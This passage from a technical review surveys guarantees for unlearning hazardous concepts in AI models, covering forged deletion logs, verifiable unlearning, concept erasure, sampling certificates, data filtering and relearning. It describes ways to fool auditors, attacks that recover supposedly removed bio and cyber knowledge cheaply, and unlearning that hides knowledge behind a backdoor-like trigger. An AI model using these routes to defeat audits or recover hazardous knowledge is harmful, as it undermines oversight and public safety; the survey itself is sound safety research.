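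Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) argue in *The Measure of Deception* that auditors could catch a forger. They calculate how much of the space of possible data would produce nearly the same training step as a given example. This share shrinks rapidly as the auditor's tolerance gets smaller, so a randomly drawn example almost never works. They conclude that a forger would have to use unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. They also cite experiments by Suliman and colleagues in which forged batches produced larger errors than ordinary hardware differences did.

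This makes forging harder, but a log is still not proof of deletion. The forged batches for LeNet-5 consisted of real images from the original dataset, so an auditor would have to notice something odd about how the developer combined them. Forging should also be easier for a hazardous concept, because similar examples produce similar training steps. A developer could replace one paper on a laboratory technique with another on the same technique, and the model would have learned the technique either way.

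### Certifying the procedure

Thudi and colleagues want auditors to check the certified algorithm's proof and also verify that the developer ran the algorithm. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes two ways to verify the run without giving the auditor the data. The developer can produce a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that a computation followed the prescribed steps, which the auditor can check without seeing the data or repeating the work. Alternatively, the developer can run the algorithm in a sealed part of a processor, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which protects the code and data even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

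Auditing a certificate with zero-knowledge proofs takes a lot of computation. According to *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), proving that even a moderately sized training run was done correctly takes orders of magnitude more computation than proving that a model computed a single answer correctly.

Verified computation doesn't rule out forging either. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could use the original log to choose substitute batches and then actually run the training steps on them. The proof would be valid, and the model would be almost the same as the original. They suggest restricting where the training data may come from, but leave the details to later work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs with defenses against two known forging attacks, one that searches random batches and one that replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbor from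 the same class.

The check also has to cover the random noise, because the certificate applies to a single run of the algorithm. Suppose a developer runs a certified algorithm 20 times and publishes the model with the best test score. Each run follows the algorithm, but the certificate doesn't cover the selection, which can favor models that happen to retain the most of what they were meant to unlearn. The auditor therefore needs to know that the developer didn't choose the random seed or discard any runs.

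### A passed audit with the concept intact

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on particular records, so a model can pass perfectly and still retain the concept. The attack compares documents in the forget set with similar documents that the model never saw. If the model has learned a laboratory technique from other papers, it will predict both groups about equally well, and the attacker will be unable to tell them apart. For example, the classifiers that Hsu and colleagues retrained without half of a class would pass, but they still recognized most of that half because they had learned the class from the other half.

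The attack can also seem to succeed when the model never trained on the forget set. This happens if the comparison documents are about unrelated subjects, because a model that knows virology will do better on the forget set than on those documents.

Auditing a claim of concept removal would require reference models trained on data that excludes the entire concept set, and a distinguisher that tests for the concept itself. The distinguisher could, for example, briefly fine-tune each model and then prompt it to explain the technique. The formula for the lower bound would stay the same, so if all 100 unlearned models could explain the technique and none of the 100 reference models could, the bound would again be about 3.5.

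The developer of a large language model might be able to afford one such reference model. With one model per side, the formula gives no bound above zero, even if the two models behave completely differently. Researchers instead try to recover the knowledge from individual unlearned models or run contrastive tests on embeddings, but neither approach yields a value for ε.

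## Guarantees that name the concept directly

A certificate based on differential privacy is defined for a list of documents, regardless of their subject. Other guarantees include the concept in their definition and apply to different parts of the system, such as the training data, the model's internal vectors or its outputs. Most do not cover the weights, so they lack the protection against later attacks that makes differential privacy attractive for published models.

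### The concept as a distribution of texts

Distributional unlearning treats a concept as a probability distribution over texts. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2026), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, developed it for requests to remove a whole domain, such as toxic language. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted texts and p₂ the distribution of the texts the developer wants to keep. The developer deletes some of the unwanted documents, and p describes the data that remain. The definition sets two conditions:

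KL(p₁‖p) ≥ a (removal)

KL(p₂‖p) ≤ b (preservation)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over texts x drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as p gives less probability to the texts that q typically produces. A large value of a therefore means that unwanted texts are improbable under the edited data, and a small value of b means that wanted texts are about as probable as before.

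The developer can delete only part of the concept set, whereas retraining without the concept would require deleting all of it. Allouah and colleagues found that a small part of a domain often accounts for much of its statistical influence. A smaller forget set also saves compute, because many unlearning methods process every example in it.

### Why overlap limits removal

The trade-off is easiest to see if each text is a single number, such as a score for how much it resembles pathogen research, and both domains are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between two such curves is half the square of the distance between their centers. A preservation budget of b = 0.02 therefore lets the center of the edited data lie 0.2 away from the center of the wanted texts, because 0.2²/2 = 0.02. To remove as much as possible, the developer should move the center the full 0.2 directly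 away from the unwanted texts.

If the two domains are 2 apart, the edited data can end up 2.2 away from the unwanted texts, which gives a removal of 2.2²/2 = 2.42. If the domains are only 0.5 apart, the distance is 0.7 and the removal is 0.245. Allouah and colleagues proved the general formula for bell curves of equal width:

largest a = (√KL(p₁‖p₂) + √b)²

| Distance between the domains | Removal with only wanted texts left (b = 0) | Largest removal at b = 0.02 | Budget needed for a removal of 2.42 |
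|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 1.445 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.42 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.12 | 0 |

A removal of 2.42 means that a typical unwanted text is about 11 times less probable under the edited data than in its own domain. For a removal of 0.245, the factor is about 1.3. If the domains are 0.5 apart, a developer needs 72 times the budget to reach a removal of 2.42, and a typical wanted text then also becomes about four times less probable.

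Real text does not follow a single bell curve, but the same problem arises in biology, where papers on vaccines and papers on pathogen enhancement discuss the same organisms and use many of the same methods and words. The developer can't move the data far from the pathogen enhancement papers without also moving it away from the vaccine papers.

### Telling the domains apart

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) restates the two conditions as a guessing game in which an observer sees one text and guesses which distribution it came from. Telling the edited data from the unwanted domain must be at least as easy as one chosen standard (removal), and telling it from the wanted domain must be at least as hard as another (preservation). Each standard is a curve relating the false alarm rate to the miss rate, like the one in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

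For the bell curves above, a balanced observer who compares the edited data with the wanted texts is wrong 46% of the time, so the budget of 0.02 does little damage. When the observer compares the edited data with the unwanted texts, the error rate is 14% if the domains are 2 apart and 36% if they are 0.5 apart. Pandey and Kulkarni prove that the same trade-off holds for bell curves in any number of dimensions. They also work out the limits for counts, such as how often a word appears in a text.

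Deleting documents may not achieve even this much. The best edited data lie beyond the wanted texts, on the side away from the unwanted ones, but any unwanted documents that remain pull the average back towards their own domain. For the two deletion procedures that Pandey and Kulkarni analyze, the provable distance from the unwanted domain is therefore at most the distance between the domains minus the shift, rather than plus the shift. With a shift of 0.2, this distance falls from 2.2 to 1.8 for the well-separated domains and from 0.7 to 0.3 for the overlapping ones. The corresponding divergence falls from 2.42 to 1.62 and from 0.245 to 0.045.

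### Choosing which documents to delete

One of the two procedures deletes unwanted documents at random. The other, which Allouah and colleagues propose, calculates the average of the wanted documents, measures how far each unwanted document is from that average, and deletes the most distant ones first. In a simulation with domains 0.5 apart, this second procedure needed a fifth as many deletions as random deletion to reach half the removal that deleting every unwanted example would give.

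The reduction in deletions was smaller on real data. Allouah and colleagues deleted profane comments, which made up 8.6% of a collection of online comments, and retrained a classifier that detects toxic language. The classifier kept recognizing about 88% of profane comments until the researchers had deleted around 80% of the profane comments in the collection. With the best selection rule, the rate then fell to about 70%. Random deletion had to remove 95% of the profane comments to reach the same rate. On CIFAR-10, deleting a well-chosen half of the cat images halved the retrained model's accuracy on cats.

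Across the datasets, achieving strong effects of this kind took 15% to 82% fewer deletions than removing the whole domain. But a model that can still answer half of the questions about a weapon would not be safe. The selection rule also keeps the unwanted documents that most resemble the wanted ones. In biology, those could be papers that describe a dangerous method in the language of ordinary research.

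The two papers also differ on when careful selection helps most. Allouah and colleagues prove that its advantage over random deletion is greatest when the domains are close together. Pandey and Kulkarni's bounds show an advantage only when the domains are at least a certain distance apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted documents. These findings need not contradict each other, because a bound can be looser than the actual result, but the benefit for overlapping domains remains uncertain.

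### A guarantee for the data only

Distributional unlearning certifies the edited data, not the model's weights. Pandey and Kulkarni explicitly claim no formal guarantee for a model. Their method chooses a forget set, and the developer must then retrain the model or run a separate unlearning algorithm. Any certificate from that algorithm would show that the model is close to one trained on the edited data.

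Allouah and colleagues prove that training on the edited data limits how well a model can predict unwanted texts on average, as measured by log-loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each text). Because the limit applies only to the average, a model might predict most papers on pathogen enhancement poorly and still have learned one complete protocol from a document that the developer kept. Both methods also need documents that someone has already sorted into wanted and unwanted, so they do not solve the problem of documents that a search misses.

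### Protecting a stated secret

Pufferfish privacy, which the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, protects a statement instead of a record. The owner of the data lists pairs of statements that an observer should not be able to tell apart. The owner also lists the scenarios, written θ, that describe how the data might have come about. For each pair s and s′, each scenario θ and each possible output w, the procedure M must satisfy

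Pr[M = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M = w | s′, θ]

and the same inequality with s and s′ swapped.

For example, s could be "the key step uses method A" and s′ "the key step uses method B". If an attacker considers the two equally likely before seeing the weights, then at ε = 0.5 they can be at most 62% sure of either afterward. This holds even if thousands of papers describe the step, because the scenarios include how the papers depend on one another. The definition therefore avoids the weakness of differential privacy for related records.

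This guarantee is much harder to apply, however. The developer has to list every sensitive statement in advance and describe what the scientific literature would look like if each one were false. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers whose beliefs fall outside the listed scenarios. The noise also has to hide a difference that appears in all the relevant papers at once, much as it would to protect a large group of records.

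### Comparing outputs with a safe model

Near access-freeness comes from copyright law, where a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a protected work C. In its strictest form, the definition requires that for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

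p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The number k measures the difference in bits. If the safe model would reproduce a passage by accident once in a billion attempts, k = 10 allows p to do so about once in a million.

To use this definition for a hazardous concept, C would have to be the full concept set. If C were a single paper, the safe model would have trained on all the other papers that explain the same technique. The definition was also never meant to stop a model from passing on ideas, which are the dangerous part of a hazardous concept. Copyright protects only the way an author expresses an idea, and Vyas and colleagues explicitly allow a model to use the ideas in protected works.

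The definition covers only outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still qualify, as long as it never produced anything similar to a protected work. The definition can therefore be met without the added noise that differential privacy requires. Their method splits the data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up so that they add to 1. A passage that only one model has memorized therefore becomes very unlikely.

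The scaling factor depends on how much the two models' outputs overlap. It is 2 (k = 1) when they overlap by half and 100 (k ≈ 6.6) when they overlap by 1%. For a hazardous concept, all the relevant documents would have to go into the same half of the training data. The developer would then already have a model that never trained on the concept, and the method could at most improve on that model's ordinary abilities. Publishing the weights would also defeat the method, because an attacker could run the model trained on the concept by itself.

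Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy a work word for word. A user can do this by sending many prompts. Suppose the limit k is 10 bits and each answer reveals the next 10 bits of a protected text. A safe model would guess those bits correctly once in 1,024 attempts, so a model that always gets them right is exactly at the limit. After 800 prompts, the user has 8,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters. An ordinary unlearning certificate doesn't weaken as the user sends more prompts.

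A single prompt can also be enough to cause copying. Cohen shows that for some training algorithms, the method of Vyas and colleagues reproduces a work verbatim when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, provided that those ideas identify it uniquely. Someone looking for a dangerous technique would naturally write such a prompt. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings, where prompts do not depend on the training data.

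Cohen proposes "clean-room" protection as an alternative. It requires that a user who would be unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it also be unlikely to copy it using the real model. Training with differential privacy provides this guarantee, but only if the developer first removes duplicates and derivatives of each protected work. A training set with several papers explaining the same laboratory technique would violate a similar requirement against duplicates of concepts.

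### Erasing a concept from embeddings

Concept erasure changes the embeddings a model computes instead of its training data. The developer labels texts by whether they express the concept, then looks for a function that removes this distinction from their embeddings. Researchers first used it to remove gender from word embeddings so that, for example, a program that sorts job applications could not rely on gender.

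Linear concept erasure protects against linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates with a threshold. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) summarizes the central result, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proved for their method LEACE in 2023. Linear erasure is perfect only when texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average embedding. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Any weighted sum of coordinates then has the same average in both groups, so logistic regression does no better than if it ignored the embedding.

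Other classifiers can still find the concept. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with hazardous texts at −3 and 3 and harmless ones at −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns nothing. But a classifier that squares the number separates the groups perfectly, because it gets 9 for every hazardous text and 1 for every harmless one. Even a simple cutoff at 2 sorts three quarters of the texts correctly. The theorem allows this because it applies to classifiers trained with standard convex losses, not to every possible cutoff.

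LEACE gives an exact guarantee about what a linear classifier can detect in the embeddings at one place in the network, but it does not limit what the whole language model can output. The layers that follow are not linear and may reconstruct the concept. An attacker with the weights can also skip the erasure step if it is a separate operation. Pandey and Kulkarni similarly describe changes to internal representations as potentially reversible.

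### The cost of perfect erasure

A stronger goal is to protect the concept against every classifier. Let A be the concept label, X the original embedding and Z the embedding after erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls erasure perfect if the mutual information I(Z; A) is zero, meaning that Z does not help at all in guessing A. A function that replaces every embedding with random numbers achieves this but destroys everything else. The paper therefore asks how much information about X can survive, and derives the limit

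I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the embedding that remains once the concept label is known.

Suppose there are eight equally likely texts, four hazardous and four harmless. Identifying one of them takes 3 bits, and the concept label accounts for 1 of these, so at most 2 bits can remain after erasure. Erasure can preserve both bits by pairing each hazardous text with a different harmless text and giving the two the same embedding. An observer can then tell which pair a text belongs to, but not which member of the pair it is.

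Mutual information counts bits but doesn't measure how useful each one is, so losing even one bit may matter a lot. For example, if the erasure pairs a paper on enhancing a virus with a paper on a vaccine, the rest of the model has to treat the two alike and can only answer questions about both or refuse both.

Keeping more information also reveals some information about the concept. For these eight texts, keeping 2.5 bits reveals at least 0.5 bits about the label, and the paper's upper bound guarantees that some erasure function reveals no more than about 0.83 bits. In controlled tests, existing methods either revealed a significant amount about the concept or lost all the useful information.

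The proofs assume a finite number of possible embeddings, none of which occurs in both groups. This is reasonable for a fixed list of words, but harder to justify for biology, where the same paragraph on cell culture could appear in a dangerous paper and a harmless one. The limit is not always achievable, because the two groups may not match up exactly. Finding the best match is computationally hard in general, but a fast approximate method comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum.

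### Certifying outputs by sampling

A developer can also certify a model's outputs without looking inside it. The developer draws prompts at random from a fixed distribution and counts how often the output shows the concept. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true rate μ is likely to exceed the observed rate m in n independent trials:

Pr[μ − m ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For a margin of t = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.05. This gives n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 samples. If 2% of the sampled outputs show the concept, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3%. A margin of t = 0.001 would take about 1.5 million samples.

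Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare. If none of the outputs shows the concept, 299 samples are enough to bound the true rate below 1% with the same confidence, because a model with a rate of 1% would produce 299 clean outputs less than 5% of the time. A rate of 1% is still not reassuring when an attacker can send hundreds of prompts.

The larger problem is that the certificate covers the average sampled prompt, not the worst one. Suppose one jailbreak always works but makes up only a millionth of the distribution. A test with 15,000 samples will miss it more than 98% of the time, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

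### A certificate for image models

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) presents a sampling certificate, developed because the results of ordinary attack tests depend on how long the attacker searches. The researchers attacked an image model that had been edited with an unlearning method called UCE to stop it from producing sexual images. The success rate was 0% with 100 attempts and 65% with 10,000, and it was still rising.

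The certificate uses random samples from a region around the concept instead of searching for individual prompts. A text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The procedure shifts this embedding in a direction associated with the concept, and a classifier checks that the shifted embedding still expresses the concept. The model then generates an image, and a second classifier checks whether the concept appears in it. The certified limit is the sum of the failure rates at both stages, the error rates of both classifiers, and a sampling margin for each of these four rates.

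Mansi and colleagues work through an example for violent images with SDXL-Turbo, a standard image model, before any unlearning:

| Part of the limit | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Shifted embeddings that the classifier did not confirm | 26.8% |
| Generated images that the classifier considered violent | 15.8% |
| Errors of the embedding classifier | 13.4% |
| Errors of the image classifier | 13.7% |
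| Sampling margins | 4.0% |
| Total | 73.7% |

The certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that the model produces violent images for at most 73.7% of the sampled embeddings. Most of this limit comes from unconfirmed embeddings and classifier errors. With the same error rates, a model that never produced a violent image would still get a limit of about 58%, so a high limit is not evidence that a model still produces the concept.

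Mansi and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two image models and three kinds of concept (artistic styles, harmful content and celebrity faces). In 32 of the 36 cases, the certified limit was higher than the success rate of every attack. For one method applied to celebrities, the limit was 65%, while the attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time. They conclude that attack tests can seriously underestimate the remaining risk. However, part of such a gap may come from the looseness of the limit.

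In the other four cases, an attack succeeded more often than the certified limit. The gap was largest for artistic styles, where one attack succeeded 50% of the time against a limit of 43%. Mansi and colleagues observe that the successful prompts hardly made sense as language and suggest that the direction used for the shift missed them. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the attackers chose their prompts instead of drawing them from the certified distribution, as attackers of a language model would also do.

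The sampling margins may also be too small. The calculation requires about 138,000 independent text samples, but the experiments used around 230 shifted versions of each of 600 prompts. Versions of the same prompt are likely to succeed or fail together. If only the 600 prompts count as independent, the margin for each text measurement grows from 0.5 to about 7.6 percentage points.

### Entangled concepts

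Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a limit on what any unlearning method for image models can achieve, whereas the certificates above start from a finished model. They consider the activations, or internal vectors, that prompts produce at one layer of the network. The activations from prompts that produce a horse occupy a region of this space, and the entanglement coefficient κ is the share of that region that also belongs to other concepts, such as donkeys. It ranges from 0 for a fully separate concept to 1 for one whose entire region overlaps with others.

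Let ℓ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the concept after unlearning, and let γ be the average distance by which unlearning moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ℓ)/L.

L limits how quickly the model's outputs can change. If an activation moves by a distance d, the probability that the image shows the concept changes by at most L · d. If a prompt always produced a horse, its activation must therefore move by at least (1 − ℓ)/L to reduce that probability to ℓ or less. Where the regions overlap, the activations for prompts about donkeys move too. If κ is above zero, no method can both remove the concept completely and leave all the other concepts untouched.

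The conclusion depends heavily on the limit L and on Wang and colleagues' assumption that successful unlearning moves every activation in the horse region by some minimum distance, whichever prompt produced it. This assumption rules out an edit that moves only the activations from horse prompts and leaves those from donkey prompts in the same region unchanged. Such an edit may be possible, because the network also passes information through other layers, which could distinguish two prompts with the same activation at this layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer does not determine the image. They checked the assumption for six existing methods that removed horses, but this cannot show that every future method will satisfy it.

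The proof also needs a regularity assumption, because κ measures a share of the horse region, whereas γ is an average over prompts about everything else. Donkeys could fill most of the horse region and still account for a small fraction of those prompts.

The experiments support the trade-off for current methods. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods of removing five objects from Stable Diffusion v1.4. On average across the objects, no method both suppressed the object in more than 90% of direct requests and preserved more than 80% of related concepts. STEREO suppressed the objects in 99.8% of direct requests but preserved only 18% of related concepts. TRUST, which is designed to protect other concepts, suppressed the objects in 94% of direct requests and preserved 76% of related concepts.

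More overlap also went with more damage. When STEREO removed castles (estimated κ = 0.27), 32% of related concepts survived, compared with 2% when it removed dogs (estimated κ = 0.89). If L is the same for both, the theorem's minimum for how far complete removal moves other concepts is 3.3 times as high for dogs as for castles. The actual distances need not have this ratio, because a method can move concepts further than the minimum, but STEREO's measured distances for related concepts had a ratio of 3.4.

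The pattern was weaker for five more objects, including snakes, trees and cars. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell only from 65% to 59% as the estimated κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate also depends on the model. For castles, it was 0.27 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 on the larger SDXL, so a developer can't reuse one model's estimate for another.

Wang and colleagues did not test harmful content, and their theorem concerns images. If it carries over to text, a developer could estimate the overlap between pathogen enhancement and vaccine research before unlearning anything. High overlap would suggest that a method that does no visible damage to vaccine research has probably left much of the hazardous knowledge in place.

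## Filtered and unlearned models compared

Developers can approximate the reference model for concept removal by training a model from scratch on data without documents about the concept. Since 2025, several groups have trained such filtered models and measured their capabilities, while others have searched unlearned models for knowledge that should have been removed.

### Filtered language models

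In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To build a filter, they collected technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialized text.

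A milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged. The strict filter probably also removed a lot of harmless biology, so the resulting model lacks some of that knowledge as well as the hazardous concept.

A model can score well above chance on the biology questions in WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore measured the effect without the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they hid the choices and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability.

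The filtered models scored no better than chance when the answer choices were hidden, and lower than the unfiltered model when the choices were visible. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, cutting the model's margin over guessing by a third. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report what share of the data the filter removed.

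They also found that a classifier's test results poorly predicted how well it would filter training data. They had tested six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The best was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. (F1 falls with both missed documents and false alarms.) But when they added a prompted classifier as a second step in the real filter, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the test documents differed too much from real training documents. If a developer reports that a filter finds 95% of hazardous documents, that figure may not hold for real training data either.

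Anthropic's filtered model still scored 5.8 percentage points above chance. It may have learned some answers from documents the filter missed, worked out others from harmless science, and guessed others from clues in the questions' wording. Only the missed documents would make it the wrong reference model for concept removal, because the other two sources would remain even if the filter had found the full concept set.

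### Filtered protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as a text model fills in missing words. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes justified this by pointing out that they filtered the training data.

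The institute's researchers and several partners tested that justification in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Because a public taxonomy records which organism each protein comes from, they could define the concept by a rule instead of a text classifier. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

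In the model with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the widest by 0.161, so the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 10% and 15%, respectively. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any model size.

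Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. One test compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both rank the mutations in the same order. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, so filtering removed most of the benefit of scale. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases, so filtering removed almost none of that benefit.

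The loss was very uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. For the influenza family, predictions of mutation effects hardly changed. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, and filtering generally did the most damage on families that model had predicted well. A filter may therefore have little effect on a family because the unfiltered model already predicted it poorly.

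Filtering only some virus families left the model's ability on the others mostly intact, so a developer can't expect a narrow filter to protect against related viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and they caution that their tests measure prediction, which nobody has yet linked to the ability to cause harm.

### Relearning and supplied knowledge

Filtering protects a published model only until someone trains it on the missing material. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models on the removed proteins, almost all the lost performance returned. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. At every size, sequence prediction recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the original training.

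Permitted data restored some of the ability too. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before the same training. But the training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* seem harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues report that they resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, whereas other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues, however, interpret the same experiment as showing roughly how many steps it takes to undo the filter, and they estimate that one such run costs about $50.

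Neither estimate includes the cost of finding and preparing the documents, which may be much harder for weapons research than for proteins in public databases. Retraining also cost more for larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Chen and colleagues left retraining to future work.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
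|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" | 3 billion parameters |
| Data removed | 8.42% of documents, 9.36% in the final phase | Not given | 0.11% to 4.8% of entries |
| Loss of hazardous ability | Down to chance with the choices hidden | A third of the margin over guessing | Correlation for viral mutations down by 0.124 |
| Cost elsewhere | None observed outside biology | No significant drop | Almost none for non-viral proteins |
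| Further training | Resisted 10,000 steps; under $100 to undo by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate | Not tested | Restored almost everything for under $80 |

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well in this test. Filtering had removed stored facts, but the models could still read a passage and use it.

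O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a model that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan. But a company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use text it is given, by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

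### Two treatments of the same model

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. The filtered and unlearned models can be compared directly because they have the same architecture and nearly the same training.

The filtered model and the circuit-broken model performed similarly on ordinary tests. Circuit breaking led to somewhat lower scores on hazardous knowledge when the answer choices were visible, and filtering led to lower scores when they were hidden. The researchers then trained both models further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered model's score did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the knowledge that came back must still have been in the model's weights.

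A certificate with a small ε would require the circuit-broken and filtered models to respond to further training in nearly the same way. They did not, so if these training runs were typical, no such certificate could hold, even though the models' initial test scores were similar. Nobody had claimed such a certificate, but the scores alone might have made one seem plausible.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the circuit-broken model was instead the safer one. It mostly failed to answer, while the filtered model used the passage. A certificate with a small ε would rule out this difference too. A developer who wants a model that can't use hazardous documents needs more than concept removal.

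Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to several attacks than filtering or circuit breaking alone. However, none of the models withstood further training on hazardous text followed by questions that included the relevant passage.

### Knowledge hidden in unlearned models

When a model regains a skill after training on hazardous text, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material anew. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger distinguished these cases by giving an attacker some of the facts that unlearning should have removed and testing whether the model then recalled others that nobody could infer from them. For example, learning the year of one historical event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model recalls the second year, that information was still in the weights after unlearning.

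An article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that accuracy on the facts the attacker did not have returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a summary of the research, concludes that none of the techniques tested could remove a significant fraction of the information.

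Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared publicly available unlearned models with their originals, neuron by neuron, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a November 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The models had been trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

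新智元 reports on a study of 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

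This count is suggestive, but it needs to be compared with a filtered model's. A model guessing among four answers would rank the correct one first about a quarter of the time. A filtered model might do considerably better on these questions, because the original model may have answered some of them from general knowledge or clues in the wording.

Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. In several cases, restoring a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. So few neurons are unlikely to contain the facts, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the network. For two other methods, reversing a single shift in the internal signals raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

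Shone and Dunlap compare one way of hiding knowledge to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's calculations. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. With other methods, including gradient ascent, the answer seemed to form about halfway through the network and was suppressed only near the output. Similarly, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, changing the decoder removed a concept from the output but left it in the internal states.

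Earlier work had been more favorable to some methods. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight techniques on three families of models. Changing the prompt restored accuracy to 57.3% after unlearning with ELM, but RMU and TAR appeared robust. Accuracy measured from the models' written answers closely matched accuracy measured from the scores they gave to the possible answers, so Jang and colleagues concluded that changes in answer format were unlikely to be hiding knowledge.

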